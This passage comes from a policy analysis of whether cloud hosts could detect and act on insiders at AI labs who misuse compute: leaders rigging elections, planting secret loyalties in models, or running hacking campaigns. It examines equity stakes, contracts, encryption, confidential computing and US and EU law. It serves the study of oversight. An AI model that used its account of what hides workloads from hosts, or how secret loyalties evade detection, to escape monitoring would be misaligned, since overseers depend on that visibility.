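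It also matters how soon a loss would appear in the hyperscaler's accounts, since executives answer for each quarter's results. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the June quarter. It records gains and losses on its OpenAI stake differently, based mainly on how much it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets at book value (their value in OpenAI's own accounts). A scandal could greatly reduce the price investors would pay for OpenAI before book value changed much, although a lasting fall in that price would force Microsoft to write the investment down.

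Anthropic's stock market listing could make its hosts more sensitive to bad news. Microsoft generally values shares at their market price when one is readily available. Once Anthropic's shares trade, a scandal could reduce Microsoft's reported profit within the same quarter. That would give Microsoft's executives more reason to prevent a scandal, but also to delay one.

### What the partnerships let a hyperscaler ask

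A shareholder without votes can still have a right to information. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to Lee, the report documented equity stakes, revenue-sharing arrangements and commitments by the labs to spend the money they received on the investor's own cloud.

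FTC staff also found that the hyperscalers had some consultation and control rights, the extent of which varied by partnership. The partnerships could also give them sensitive technical and business information that other companies did not have.

A partner that knows roughly what the lab intends to train, and when, could use that to interpret usage metadata, because it can tell when a huge new job isn't on the schedule. A right to be consulted also makes it easier to ask about an odd job, because a partner that regularly discusses the lab's plans can bring it up without seeming to accuse anyone.

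But the FTC staff studied whether these deals would lock labs in or shut rivals out, and did not test whether the rights would expose wrongdoing. Hyperscalers negotiate consultation rights to protect their investments. If a lab's leaders are behind the misuse, the managers a hyperscaler talks to could also leave the private project out of the plans they share.

The report also describes the partnerships at an early stage. Microsoft has since given up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing needs, according to TechRadar's *'We are pushing the frontier across our entire AI stack'*. Infobae, again relying on TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in the October 2025 restructuring, in return for OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If that is right, Microsoft has less influence over OpenAI and depends more on its spending, which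 would make Microsoft less likely to police the lab.

### Unpaid bills and a share of sales

OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September 2026, or about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the September quarter's rate. Microsoft usually asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days, so the debt is only slightly larger than expected from a customer that pays on time. Some of it may also be revenue share, which is paid on a different schedule.

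The debt does make an abrupt break more expensive, because a lab that loses its machines overnight also loses the income it earns from them, and it might dispute the last bill or be unable to pay it. Microsoft could absorb the loss, since writing off the whole debt would cost about a fifth of its $36.6 billion net profit in that quarter. A smaller compute provider that had borrowed to build for a single lab might not be able to.

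Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. TechCrunch has reported that the share is 20%, though neither company has confirmed that figure. It has also reported that OpenAI must keep paying until 2030, up to a cap. Ámbito reported that, according to leaked documents, the net payments were $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft has not said how much of its OpenAI revenue now comes from these payments and how much from renting out computers.

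Microsoft would lose OpenAI's rent as soon as it switched off the machines, but it might keep its revenue share, because OpenAI can run on other clouds and would still owe Microsoft part of its sales. That share is worth something only if OpenAI keeps selling, so Microsoft has a reason to want OpenAI in particular to do well. A host that receives only rent could replace a disgraced lab with a respectable one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology give it another reason to want OpenAI to succeed. Microsoft said in April that it was using the technology to cut costs and evaluate its products.

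### Whether a threat to cut off a lab is believable

A threat works only if its target believes it would be carried out. Suppose Microsoft tells OpenAI's leaders to explain a suspicious project or lose every machine they rent from it. They can work out that cutting them off would cost Microsoft about $10 billion in revenue each quarter until it found new customers, put payment for past work at risk, and damage a company of which it owns nearly 25%, so they might well decide that Microsoft is bluffing.

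Lee calls these relationships "too entangled to fail". If Microsoft faltered, OpenAI would lose computing power, and if OpenAI's growth stalled, Azure would lose an important source of growth. Lee is writing about financial stability, but the same entanglement would make a hyperscaler's strongest threat hard to believe.

OpenAI could also point to the ordinary users who would lose its service, and Microsoft might find them a convenient reason to wait.

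A threat to cut off a lab is also weaker when the lab has several hosts. When Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud, it could have stopped nearly everything OpenAI did. Now Oracle, Amazon or Google could take on at least some of the work if they had machines free. Microsoft would bear most of the financial loss from a break but achieve much less. Before anyone made a threat, a lab's leaders could also move a questionable project to a host less likely to investigate it.

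Smaller steps are more believable. A hyperscaler could suspend one job, which would cost it almost nothing in revenue. It could also decline to supply the next batch of chips. That would seriously affect a lab that needs to grow, but in a tight market it would cost the hyperscaler very little, because another customer would take the chips. In October 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts that he felt better each time the company turned some business down, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He was explaining why Microsoft didn't want too much demand of a single kind, not discussing misuse, but his remark shows that a hyperscaler can be comfortable refusing to expand.

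Refusing to supply new chips would work slowly. It might make a lab's leaders answer questions, but it wouldn't stop a project already running on existing machines. In an urgent case, such as a hacking campaign in progress, the hyperscaler would need to stop the specific job, and it might not be able to tell which one that was.

### Could the hyperscaler simply find another tenant?

A good counterargument is that if computing power is scarce, a hyperscaler that evicts a lab can rent the same chips to someone else and lose very little. Its threat to evict would then be credible, and revenue would be a weak excuse for staying silent.

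There is strong evidence that cloud capacity was scarce in 2026. In July, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that demand for Azure still exceeded capacity, and that the extra capacity the company found during the quarter was "quickly monetized". She also described the infrastructure as "pretty fungible", meaning that Microsoft can move it from one use to another. According to AlphaSense, the October results showed that demand still exceeded supply, and some capacity that Microsoft had arranged to rent from other companies was arriving late. Microsoft would have had plenty of uses for a few hundred thousand chips that autumn.

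A hyperscaler that stopped serving a lab could use the freed chips itself as well as rent them to other customers. The Decoder reported in January that Microsoft was rationing its scarce AI chips, giving priority to its own products, then its researchers, then Azure customers. Freed chips could go to all three. They could also replace chips that Microsoft would otherwise have to buy. It spent $45.2 billion on equipment and buildings in the September quarter, roughly three-quarters of it on short-lived items, mainly processors. A hyperscaler in that position might recover part of its loss by buying fewer chips for a while.

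Some of the lost demand might return through other labs. If people could no longer use ChatGPT, many would turn to Claude or Google's Gemini, whose developers would need more computing power to serve them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, already rents computing power from Microsoft.

The reply is less convincing given how much capacity OpenAI rents. Finding buyers for all of it would be much harder than finding one for a small amount of spare capacity. In the September quarter, Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion, up 48% (about $10.8 billion) from a year earlier, and Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was about $10 billion. If most of that $10 billion was rent, replacing OpenAI would take new business equal to nearly a year of Azure's growth, part of which probably came from OpenAI.

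Two invented cases show how much depends on the market. A lab has three years left on a contract worth $40 billion a year, or $120 billion in total. In a tight market, the hyperscaler fills the machines after three months at the same price and loses $10 billion of revenue, about 8% of the contract. In a weak market, the machines stand idle for a year and then bring in 60% of the old rent. The loss is:

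$40 billion + 0.4 × $80 billion = $72 billion

That is 60% of the contract. The hyperscaler would save some electricity on idle machines, but it would already have paid for the chips, which lose value whether or not anyone uses them.

Nobody can be sure which market a hyperscaler would face, and the scandal itself could change that market. If the public learned that a top lab's leaders had used AI to seize political influence, investors and business customers might pull back from AI in general, and the hyperscaler would be looking for tenants when they were hardest to find. Nadella said on the July call that the industry was reading about 1873, when a railway boom ended in a financial panic. He thinks long-term demand is sound but expects ups and downs.

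Hyperscalers also differ in how easily they could rent a lab's computing capacity to other customers. Microsoft has planned for this. Hood told analysts that the company can slow its chip purchases if demand changes, and that it has a wide range of customers. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from outside the frontier labs. Amazon would find it harder, because Anthropic uses chips that Amazon designed, and a new customer whose software runs on Nvidia's chips would have to adapt it first.

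Oracle probably has the least freedom to act against a lab it hosts. Its reported contract with OpenAI is enormous for a company of its size, and lenders expect repayment even if OpenAI leaves. A campus designed for one lab may suit only a few other companies. Oracle may be the least able of the four hosts to afford losing a lab, even though it has the least equity to protect and would look the most independent if judged by ownership alone.

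A hyperscaler can best make up lost rent by leasing the chips to others when it has many customers, the market is tight, and it needs to take back only part of a lab's machines. That describes Microsoft in late 2026 fairly well. It could probably suspend a large OpenAI project and find new customers for the chips within weeks, so its executives would be exaggerating if they gave lost rent as their reason for not acting. They would have a better case if they cited Microsoft's equity stake, its revenue share and the contracts for later years, which it couldn't recover by renting out the chips again.

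Acting against a lab could also worry the cloud company's other customers. If Microsoft shut down OpenAI's work, a bank on the same cloud might wonder how closely Microsoft was looking at the bank's own work, and whether Microsoft had promised not to.

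## Privacy promises and the rights a hyperscaler keeps

Microsoft has promised the bank that its staff will not have access to the bank's data by default, and Amazon and Google make similar promises to their own tenants. These promises protect customer content, such as a lab's code, model weights and prompts. They restrict the use of metadata much less, and they still let each company investigate a tenant it suspects, to some extent.

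### What the three companies promise

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, compares the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's promise is probably the strictest. Amazon needs a customer's permission before it opens or uses their content, and it hands content over only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. It also says it builds no backdoors into its products, gives no government its encryption keys, and answers requests for information only if they come through a valid legal process, such as a subpoena. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, as long as it follows its own security measures.

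Suppose Google suspects that someone at a lab is running a hacking campaign from Google's machines. The attack could put Google's own service at risk, so a right to "secure, and monitor" that service might justify looking at the files involved. That right would be a much weaker justification for searching a lab's training data for a secret loyalty, which doesn't endanger Google's network. Amazon would need consent or a legal order in both cases.

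The lab's leaders can give that consent within hours when the suspect is a rogue employee, but in a leadership case the people Amazon would normally ask are the suspects. Amazon's customer is the company, not its chief executive, so independent directors might be able to consent on the company's behalf. But Amazon would first have to tell them of its suspicion, often with only an odd pattern of chip use as evidence, and the engineers who could open the files would still report to the chief executive.

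These are standard terms. A lab that spends tens of billions of dollars with a host probably negotiates its own, and it has more reason to ask for stricter privacy terms than looser ones.

### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

The three companies also offer technical protection, so customers don't have to rely on a promise alone. How much it hides depends on who holds the encryption key and what the machine is doing at the time.

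Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, and Amazon has encrypted every new file in its main storage service since January 2023. If the cloud company holds the key, encryption protects a lab against someone who steals a disk, but not against the cloud company.

All three let customers go further. According to Lu, Amazon and Microsoft customers can keep their own encryption keys. A lab that does so can store its model weights on Microsoft's disks in a form that Microsoft can't read. But chips can't train or run a large model on encrypted weights at any useful speed. So when the lab starts a job, its software decrypts the weights into the machine's memory, and an operator with deep enough control of the machine could copy them from there.

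Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip. It then produces a signed report of the hardware and software running there. The lab checks the report and, if nothing is wrong, sends the key that decrypts its model weights. The chip decrypts the weights only inside the protected area, so the cloud company's own software can read only scrambled data from that memory. In Amazon's version, maintenance staff can use only a short list of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. For a large AI job, the protection also has to cover the AI chips and the connections between them, or the data is exposed in transit.

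| Protection | What it hides from the cloud company | What the cloud company can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with the cloud company's keys | Nothing, if the company chooses to use the key | Stored files and all usage metadata |
| Encryption with customer-held keys | Stored files | Data in memory, if an operator breaks into the machine; all usage metadata |
| Encrypted network traffic | The contents of messages | Their volume, timing and destination |
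| Confidential computing | Data in memory while a job runs | Chip-hours, electricity use, network volume and the account that pays |

None of these protections stops a hyperscaler from switching off the machine and ending a job it cannot read. The company may have to decide whether to do that using only metadata.

Customers can turn on confidential computing. A lab's leaders would have a legitimate reason to do so even if they also had something to hide, because every frontier lab wants to protect its weights from theft. A host could therefore learn almost nothing from a lab's request for the strongest protection available.

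### Why privacy is worth so much to a hyperscaler

Banks, hospitals and governments store confidential data on the same clouds as AI labs. If they learned that a hyperscaler had opened one tenant's files based on a suspicion, they would have to ask what would lead it to open theirs.

Even a small loss of trust could cost more than a hyperscaler gains by catching a thief. In the earlier example, a host with a 24% stake in a lab saved $120 million by stopping a $500 million theft. Suppose the same host makes $80 billion a year in profit from its other cloud customers. The share of that profit it would have to lose, for one year, to cancel the gain is:

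$120 million / $80 billion = 0.15%

This probably exaggerates the danger, since moving to another cloud is slow and expensive, and some customers would approve of a host that had stopped a crime. But the calculation shows why a manager would hesitate to open a lab's files for the sake of the shares alone. It also leaves out any harm to the public, which could be far larger than either figure.

Rival labs would be the most worried. Google rents machines to Anthropic and OpenAI while selling its own Gemini models. If Google read Anthropic's training code, even for an honest reason, OpenAI might suspect that Google's researchers would see OpenAI's code next. Labs already worry about what their hosts can learn from ordinary business. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could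 favour their own models.

However, customers tolerate some searches. In American court cases that Lu discusses, Google had compared users' files with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, although no law required it to search. Microsoft told a court that such material on its services could substantially harm its reputation. Both companies therefore decided that searching was better for business, and both still sell privacy to their cloud customers.

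That kind of search is narrow, though, because a computer only compares each file with a list of known images. Nobody has a list of files that would reveal a secret loyalty or an executive's private scheme, so a hyperscaler looking for insider misuse would have to read much more widely, which would frighten its other customers.

### The value of not knowing

American law requires online platforms to report the child abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it. A company under this kind of rule has nothing to report if it does not search.

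A hyperscaler has a similar reason not to look for insider misuse. If Amazon's staff read a message in which a lab's leaders planned to rig an election, Amazon would have to choose between reporting an important partner and knowingly keeping quiet. If its hardware prevented anyone at Amazon from reading the message, the company would avoid that choice and could truthfully tell investigators that it had no way of knowing about the plan.

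Lu writes that providers have "deliberately limited their own visibility into customer data" to assure customers of their privacy, and there is no need to suspect a worse motive. But a company that adopts confidential computing entirely for its customers' sake can still benefit from it when a scandal breaks, so nobody inside the company has much reason to ask whether the protection goes too far.

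Even if a hyperscaler cannot read a lab's content, it can review usage metadata, which no encryption hides from it. Lu finds that the leading providers already monitor how tenants use their machines, for performance, resource management and security, although she found no public sign that they examine the models tenants train. Microsoft relied on its own business records when it reviewed an Israeli military unit's use of Azure in 2025. "We cannot look" is therefore a good answer to questions about a lab's files, and a fair one about an executive's private use of a model, which would barely show in the usage records. It is a poor answer when the question is why several thousand chips spent a month on a project that nobody could identify.

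Reviewing metadata also intrudes on a lab's privacy. The size and timing of a lab's training runs would interest any competitor, and all three hyperscalers compete with the labs they host. A lab could reasonably object if the people checking its usage for signs of misuse worked alongside the people planning the host's own models. A hyperscaler could address this by keeping the reviewers separate and limiting what they may pass on.

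Ignorance is also a weaker defence than it seems. If a hyperscaler keeps usage records but never reviews them, investigators could search them after a scandal, find the unusual workload in a few days, and ask why nobody at the company had noticed it in two years.

### Do a host's staff count as a lab's insiders?

Labs have their own reasons to guard against their hosts, as a public dispute over Anthropic's security policy in November 2025 illustrates. The policy then in force committed Anthropic to protecting the weights of its strongest models against several kinds of thief, including corporate espionage teams. It made an exception for "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

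A critic outside Anthropic argued that the company was breaking this commitment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, so a senior executive at any of them could order a team to copy the weights. Such a team would count as a corporate espionage team, which the policy covered. The critic doubted that current data centres could protect the weights from attackers with unlimited physical access to the machines, but put the chance of an attempt within a year at only about 6%.

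Anthropic staff replied that this threat was outside the policy's scope. One of them read "insiders" to include people at a partner company who have authorised access to the weights, and did not think there were thousands of such people. The critic answered that most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own employees, and that the executives they were worried about had physical access but no authorisation. The Anthropic employee wasn't persuaded but agreed to push for clearer wording. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

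The two sides also disagreed about what a host could do in practice. One participant pointed out that Amazon's system has no administrator account that can read customer data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it.

Nobody in the dispute claimed that a host had tried to steal weights. If the critic was right about the hardware, a hyperscaler that says it cannot see a tenant's data could still see it, but only by attacking its own machines. The hyperscaler cannot see the data even when it has a good reason to if the defenders of Amazon's design were right.

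The protection a lab wants against theft by its cloud host would also hide misuse from that host. If Anthropic's leaders are honest but worry about Google copying Claude, they will ask for hardware whose contents Google can't read. A dishonest chief executive who took over later would have the same protection.

### What acceptable-use rules cover

Hyperscalers make privacy promises to their tenants, but they also set rules about what tenants may do. Lu quotes Amazon's acceptable-use policy, which bans "any illegal or fraudulent activity", violating other people's rights, and encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm. Amazon reserves the right to investigate any suspected violation. Google's policy bans illegal activity, spreading viruses and any "unlawful or invasive purpose".

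These rules clearly cover an employee who steals chips for a hacking campaign and an executive who uses an unreleased model to trade on inside information. An executive who uses the same model to plan a friend's election campaign may not be breaking any rule, unless the help amounts to an illegal donation. Engineers who plant a secret loyalty are presumably helping to defraud whoever buys the model, but a hyperscaler might struggle to identify a victim until the lab sells it. The rules focus on illegal acts and harm to others, whereas much insider misuse is wrong because the insiders have no legitimate authority to use the lab's systems that way.

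Amazon also promises not to open customer content without consent. Its right to investigate is compatible with that promise if investigating means reviewing usage metadata and asking the lab questions. A lab would probably object to any broader reading, and the promise would support its objection.

A hyperscaler could learn more from automatic abuse monitoring, in which software scans prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. This is easiest where the cloud company runs the model for its customers. A lab that rents machines runs its own models on them, so its internal prompts need not pass through the host's scanner. If a hyperscaler offered monitoring for such labs and let trusted ones opt out, a frontier lab could ask for an exemption, citing its safety testing, and the exemption would cover the chief executive as well as the testers.

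### Suspending a job or ending a contract

A hyperscaler that finds a violation may want to suspend a job while it investigates, a smaller step than ending the contract. Ending a contract with a frontier lab appears difficult. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), citing Data Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled except for a serious breach that goes uncorrected. Anthropic must also pay for capacity it doesn't use. Hindustan Times puts the minimum commitments at $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

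If the exception for breach binds the hosts as well as Anthropic, a host that wants to leave must first identify a serious breach and give Anthropic a chance to fix it. That works if a rogue employee is responsible, because the lab can fix the problem by dismissing the employee. If the lab's leaders are responsible, it warns them and gives them time to hide the evidence. A host with only a 29% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, would also risk a lawsuit over a contract worth more than $100 billion.

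The minimum payments do give the hosts some protection against retaliation. If Amazon asked an awkward question, Anthropic could not punish it by immediately moving its business to Google, unless it was willing to pay both companies. Anthropic could still refuse to renew, but Amazon would not face that for a decade. A hyperscaler with a contract like this is freer to question the lab than its dependence on the lab would suggest.

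Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also runs his AI business, are much easier to leave. Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the filings both companies made to the American financial regulator. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX told the regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", and Musk has said that it was SpaceX that wanted a short term.

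In May 2026, Musk also claimed that SpaceX had the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". But Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the companies' announcement contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. It is therefore safer to treat this as Musk's own statement than as a contract term. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

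SpaceX can use its confirmed right to cancel without finding any harm. Because SpaceX would not have to prove anything, the right is easier to use against a lab whose leaders are misusing its systems, but also easier to abuse. SpaceX sells a rival model, Grok, and Gizmodo quotes Musk as saying that "we might need it back at some point" if computing power became scarce. An outsider who saw SpaceX give notice could not tell whether it had discovered misuse or simply wanted the chips. After receiving notice, a lab's leaders would have 90 days to finish a project or move it to another host.

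## What the law requires, permits and forbids

A large cloud company's contracts let it question a customer, but as of late 2026 hardly any law requires it to. American and European rules require cloud companies to report certain things once they know about them, but don't require them to look for such things. Few of those rules would cover people inside a lab using its AI to gain power. An American privacy law also limits what a cloud company can give the police without being asked.

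### Duties that start with knowledge

The clearest American reporting duty concerns child sexual abuse material. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online provider must report such material as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of it. Congress has raised the maximum penalty for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. It was $150,000 in the U.S. Code (2022), and by January 2026 it was $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users. Neither version requires a provider to monitor anyone.

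The law also protects providers that report child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. DiTomasso*, a case involving the chat site Omegle, the court explained that a provider that makes a required report is immune from civil and criminal liability for disclosing the user's information. So a company that finds this material knows what to report, where to send it and that it is protected from liability for doing so. A hyperscaler with evidence that a lab's chief executive was rigging an election would have no comparable instructions or protection.

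Export controls are stricter about deliberate ignorance. The US Commerce Department's rules restrict who abroad may receive advanced technology, and many of the duties depend on what the exporter knows. Under the rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company wilfully avoids the facts. A cloud company that deliberately ignored signs of a forbidden foreign user could therefore be treated as if it knew. But these rules protect national security against foreign buyers and certain military uses. They might apply if a lab's insiders were secretly working for a foreign army, but not if an American executive used American machines to influence a US election.

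The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring cloud companies to report a power grab. Article 18 requires a hosting company, which can include a cloud provider, to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The company must report a suspicion even without actual knowledge of a crime, but under Article 8 it has no general obligation to monitor what customers store or to look for illegal activity. A violent coup would meet the Article 18 threshold, but insider trading would not. A secret loyalty planted in a model might qualify only once somebody planned to use the model to hurt people. The act covers services offered to customers in the EU, so it may not apply to a job that an American lab runs on American machines.

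Two older offences in American criminal law punish people who know of certain crimes and conceal them without reporting them. One applies to federal felonies and the other to treason. For felonies, courts generally require an active step to hide the crime, so a hyperscaler that deleted usage records to protect a lab's leaders could be guilty, while one that merely said nothing probably would not be. The treason offence could matter in an armed attempt to overthrow the government, but the Constitution defines treason too narrowly to include rigging an election.

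### The proposed rule on foreign customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule, which requires companies to verify who a customer is and, in this version, to report some of what the customer does. According to Lu, the draft would have required American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and network addresses. Companies would have had to report only the training runs they knew about, and the draft did not require them to scan anyone's work.

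The draft covered foreigners because it was meant to stop foreign hackers from misusing American cloud services. Export controls on chips left a different gap. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) told the department that Chinese companies could legally rent, through the cloud, chips they were not allowed to buy. It recommended identity checks on very large users rather than a ban, partly because a cloud company can cut off rented chips at any time, but nobody can recall a chip that has been shipped. A separate requirement had American labs report to the government themselves, so cloud companies would report on their foreign customers but not on a lab like OpenAI.

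The proposal rested on two executive orders. Biden's order of October 2023 was the source of the duty to report training runs, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The other order, from Trump's first term, called for identity checks on foreign customers. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025, so the identity checks were still only a proposal, and the order behind the reporting requirement had already been revoked.

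Even if the rule had been finalized, it would have missed misuse by insiders. An engineer or chief executive who misuses chips at Anthropic works through the account of an American company whose identity Amazon already knows.

### Laws that bind the lab

The newer AI laws cover what happens inside a lab, but they make the lab responsible for reporting it. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident, according to Kwon and Casper, and New York's RAISE Act gives it 72 hours. New York also makes developers register, so officials at least know which companies to watch. Under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

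According to Kwon and Casper, all of these duties fall on the developer. The EU act calls the responsible company the "provider", meaning the provider of the AI model or system, not the company that rents out the machines. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build models, so these laws may bind them as developers of their own AI, but that doesn't make them responsible for reporting on a tenant's AI.

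A developer's duty to report works reasonably well in a rogue employee case. If Anthropic discovers that an engineer has tampered with a model, its managers have a deadline for reporting it and a reason to comply. But in a leadership case, the people responsible for the misuse also decide whether an incident has occurred. The cloud company could contradict a false report, but these laws don't require it to provide its records.

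The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary promise that no court can enforce. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of the three main hyperscalers, Google signed but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which are ways for a company to police itself. An auditor at OpenAI could still give Microsoft someone to call who doesn't work for the chief executive.

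### What a host may hand over

A hyperscaler that wants to warn somebody has to consider the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that covers companies offering storage or computer processing to the public. A provider may not knowingly disclose customer content to anyone unless an exception applies. It also needs an exception to give other customer records to a government body, but it may give those records to anyone else without one.

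Amazon could show usage metadata, such as a strange pattern of chip use, to one of a lab's independent directors or to an outside auditor without breaking this law, although its contract with the lab might forbid that. It could not volunteer the same records to the FBI unless an exception applied. Police can demand records with a subpoena or court order, but they would need to suspect something first.

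One exception lets a provider tell the government what it has found if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Messages planning an armed coup next week would easily meet that test, but messages planning to trade on inside information or flood an election with fake supporters would not. A secretly loyal model that an army intends to deploy next year is a harder case, because the danger may be enormous but is not immediate.

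A provider may also make disclosures needed to protect its own rights or property. This exception would help Google if an insider's hacking campaign threatened Google's network. It would help less if an employee stole chip time that the lab had already paid for, since the lab would be the victim. A hyperscaler could argue that its shares in the lab are also property, but a court would probably be sceptical because the exception protects the company as a service provider.

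The exception for accidental discoveries gives companies a reason not to look for incriminating content. It lets a provider give the police content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. A technician who sees an incriminating message while repairing a machine could pass it on, but an investigator who searched for the same message could not use this exception, though another might apply.

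A lab could also consent to disclosure, though in a leadership case that consent would have to come from its independent directors.

Lawyers could dispute how far the act covers a lab's computing, since Congress wrote it with email and remote data processing in mind. They might argue that a data-center campus built for one lab is not a service offered "to the public", or that model weights are not communications. But a hyperscaler's lawyers probably wouldn't risk a partnership worth more than $100 billion on either argument.

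None of this stops a hyperscaler from suspending a job, because switching off a machine doesn't disclose any information. The act therefore makes it easier for a hyperscaler to cut off a lab than to explain to the authorities why it did so.

### When a company searches for the government

A host that worked too closely with the police could also endanger a prosecution. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not normally restrict private companies. If Google opens a file for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, the government can generally use what it found. But if Google searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent, and the search must then meet the Fourth Amendment's standard.

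American courts disagree about where that line is. Lu finds that three federal appeals courts consider whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or itself. Two others ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government, and any one of these is enough. Companies have needed little evidence of a private motive. In one case, Facebook's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for scanning was enough.

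By that standard, a hyperscaler's financial ties to a lab are useful. Microsoft owns 24% of OpenAI, so it has an obvious private reason to look for thieves there. It could also cite its acceptable-use rules. A host without a stake would have to rely on its own such rules and its reputation.

Lu's main concern is what a new law could demand. A duty to report misuse that a provider already knows about would probably leave the provider a private party, as the duty to report child abuse material does. But if a law required providers to inspect training data, a court might treat every such inspection as a government search. Cloud companies have built their services to avoid seeing that data, so they would struggle to claim that they had started reading it for business reasons.

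If software flags a lab's files as suspicious, a hyperscaler might forward them to the police without any employee opening them. Appeals courts are split on whether the police may then open the files without a warrant, with two ruling that they may not and two allowing it. The hyperscaler could strengthen the case by having an employee check the files first, but it has promised tenants not to read them.

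The Constitution protects usage metadata much less than content. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that callers had no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dialled, because the phone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and usage logs the same way, but to protect encrypted content. The Stored Communications Act can still limit a company's freedom to volunteer metadata that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect.

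A tenant might also lose some protection by accepting the host's terms, and courts are split on this too. One held that a Microsoft customer had agreed to a search by accepting terms that let Microsoft look at private folders. Another held that a provider's right to read emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. The three hyperscalers' terms do not say that the companies will monitor content for the police, so Lu doubts that those terms amount to consent.

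Lu also sees a limit in the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually accept rules that require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the length of a training run. They are likely to be stricter if a cloud company has to give its opinion on whether a model could be dangerous. Lu argues that an order to write software that breaks the company's own encryption would be unconstitutional, because it would force the company to write code that contradicts its public promises. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help opening a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got in another way, so the court never settled the question.

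Much of this is prediction. Lu notes that courts have not agreed on whether people can reasonably expect privacy for data stored in the cloud, and some scholars deny that encryption creates such a right. Her analysis concerns what the government may order or use in court, so it gives a hyperscaler no reason to avoid reviewing its own billing records.

### Knowing and carrying on

A company with no duty to report a wrongdoer might still be liable for helping one. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). After an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*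 explains that the law required conscious and culpable participation, which the family's allegations did not show.

The Supreme Court reasoned that American law imposes no general duty to rescue. Someone who watches a robbery and doesn't call the police has not aided the robber. Without that limit, the judges warned, ordinary merchants could be liable for any misuse of what they sell. Inaction can be wrongful if the person has a separate duty to act, but hyperscalers have hardly any such duties.

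The same decision also shows how a helper can become liable, through its discussion of *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and did not know about the killing. But she had kept the books for his stolen goods, taken customers' payments in her own name and falsified her tax returns. An appeals court held her liable for the death because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she helped with. It used six factors to decide whether her help was substantial. The table applies these factors to a hyperscaler that suspects a lab's leaders but keeps serving them.

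| Factor | Hamilton | The hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| What the wrongdoer did | Burglary, with a risk of violence | Anything from insider trading to a coup |
| How much help | Bookkeeping and payments for stolen goods | Much of the lab's computing power |
| Presence | Absent from the killing | The work runs in its buildings |
| Relationship | Had lived with the burglar for five years | Host, part owner and business partner |
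| State of mind | Meant his thefts to succeed | Probably wants no part in the misuse |
| How long | Until his arrest | Potentially years |

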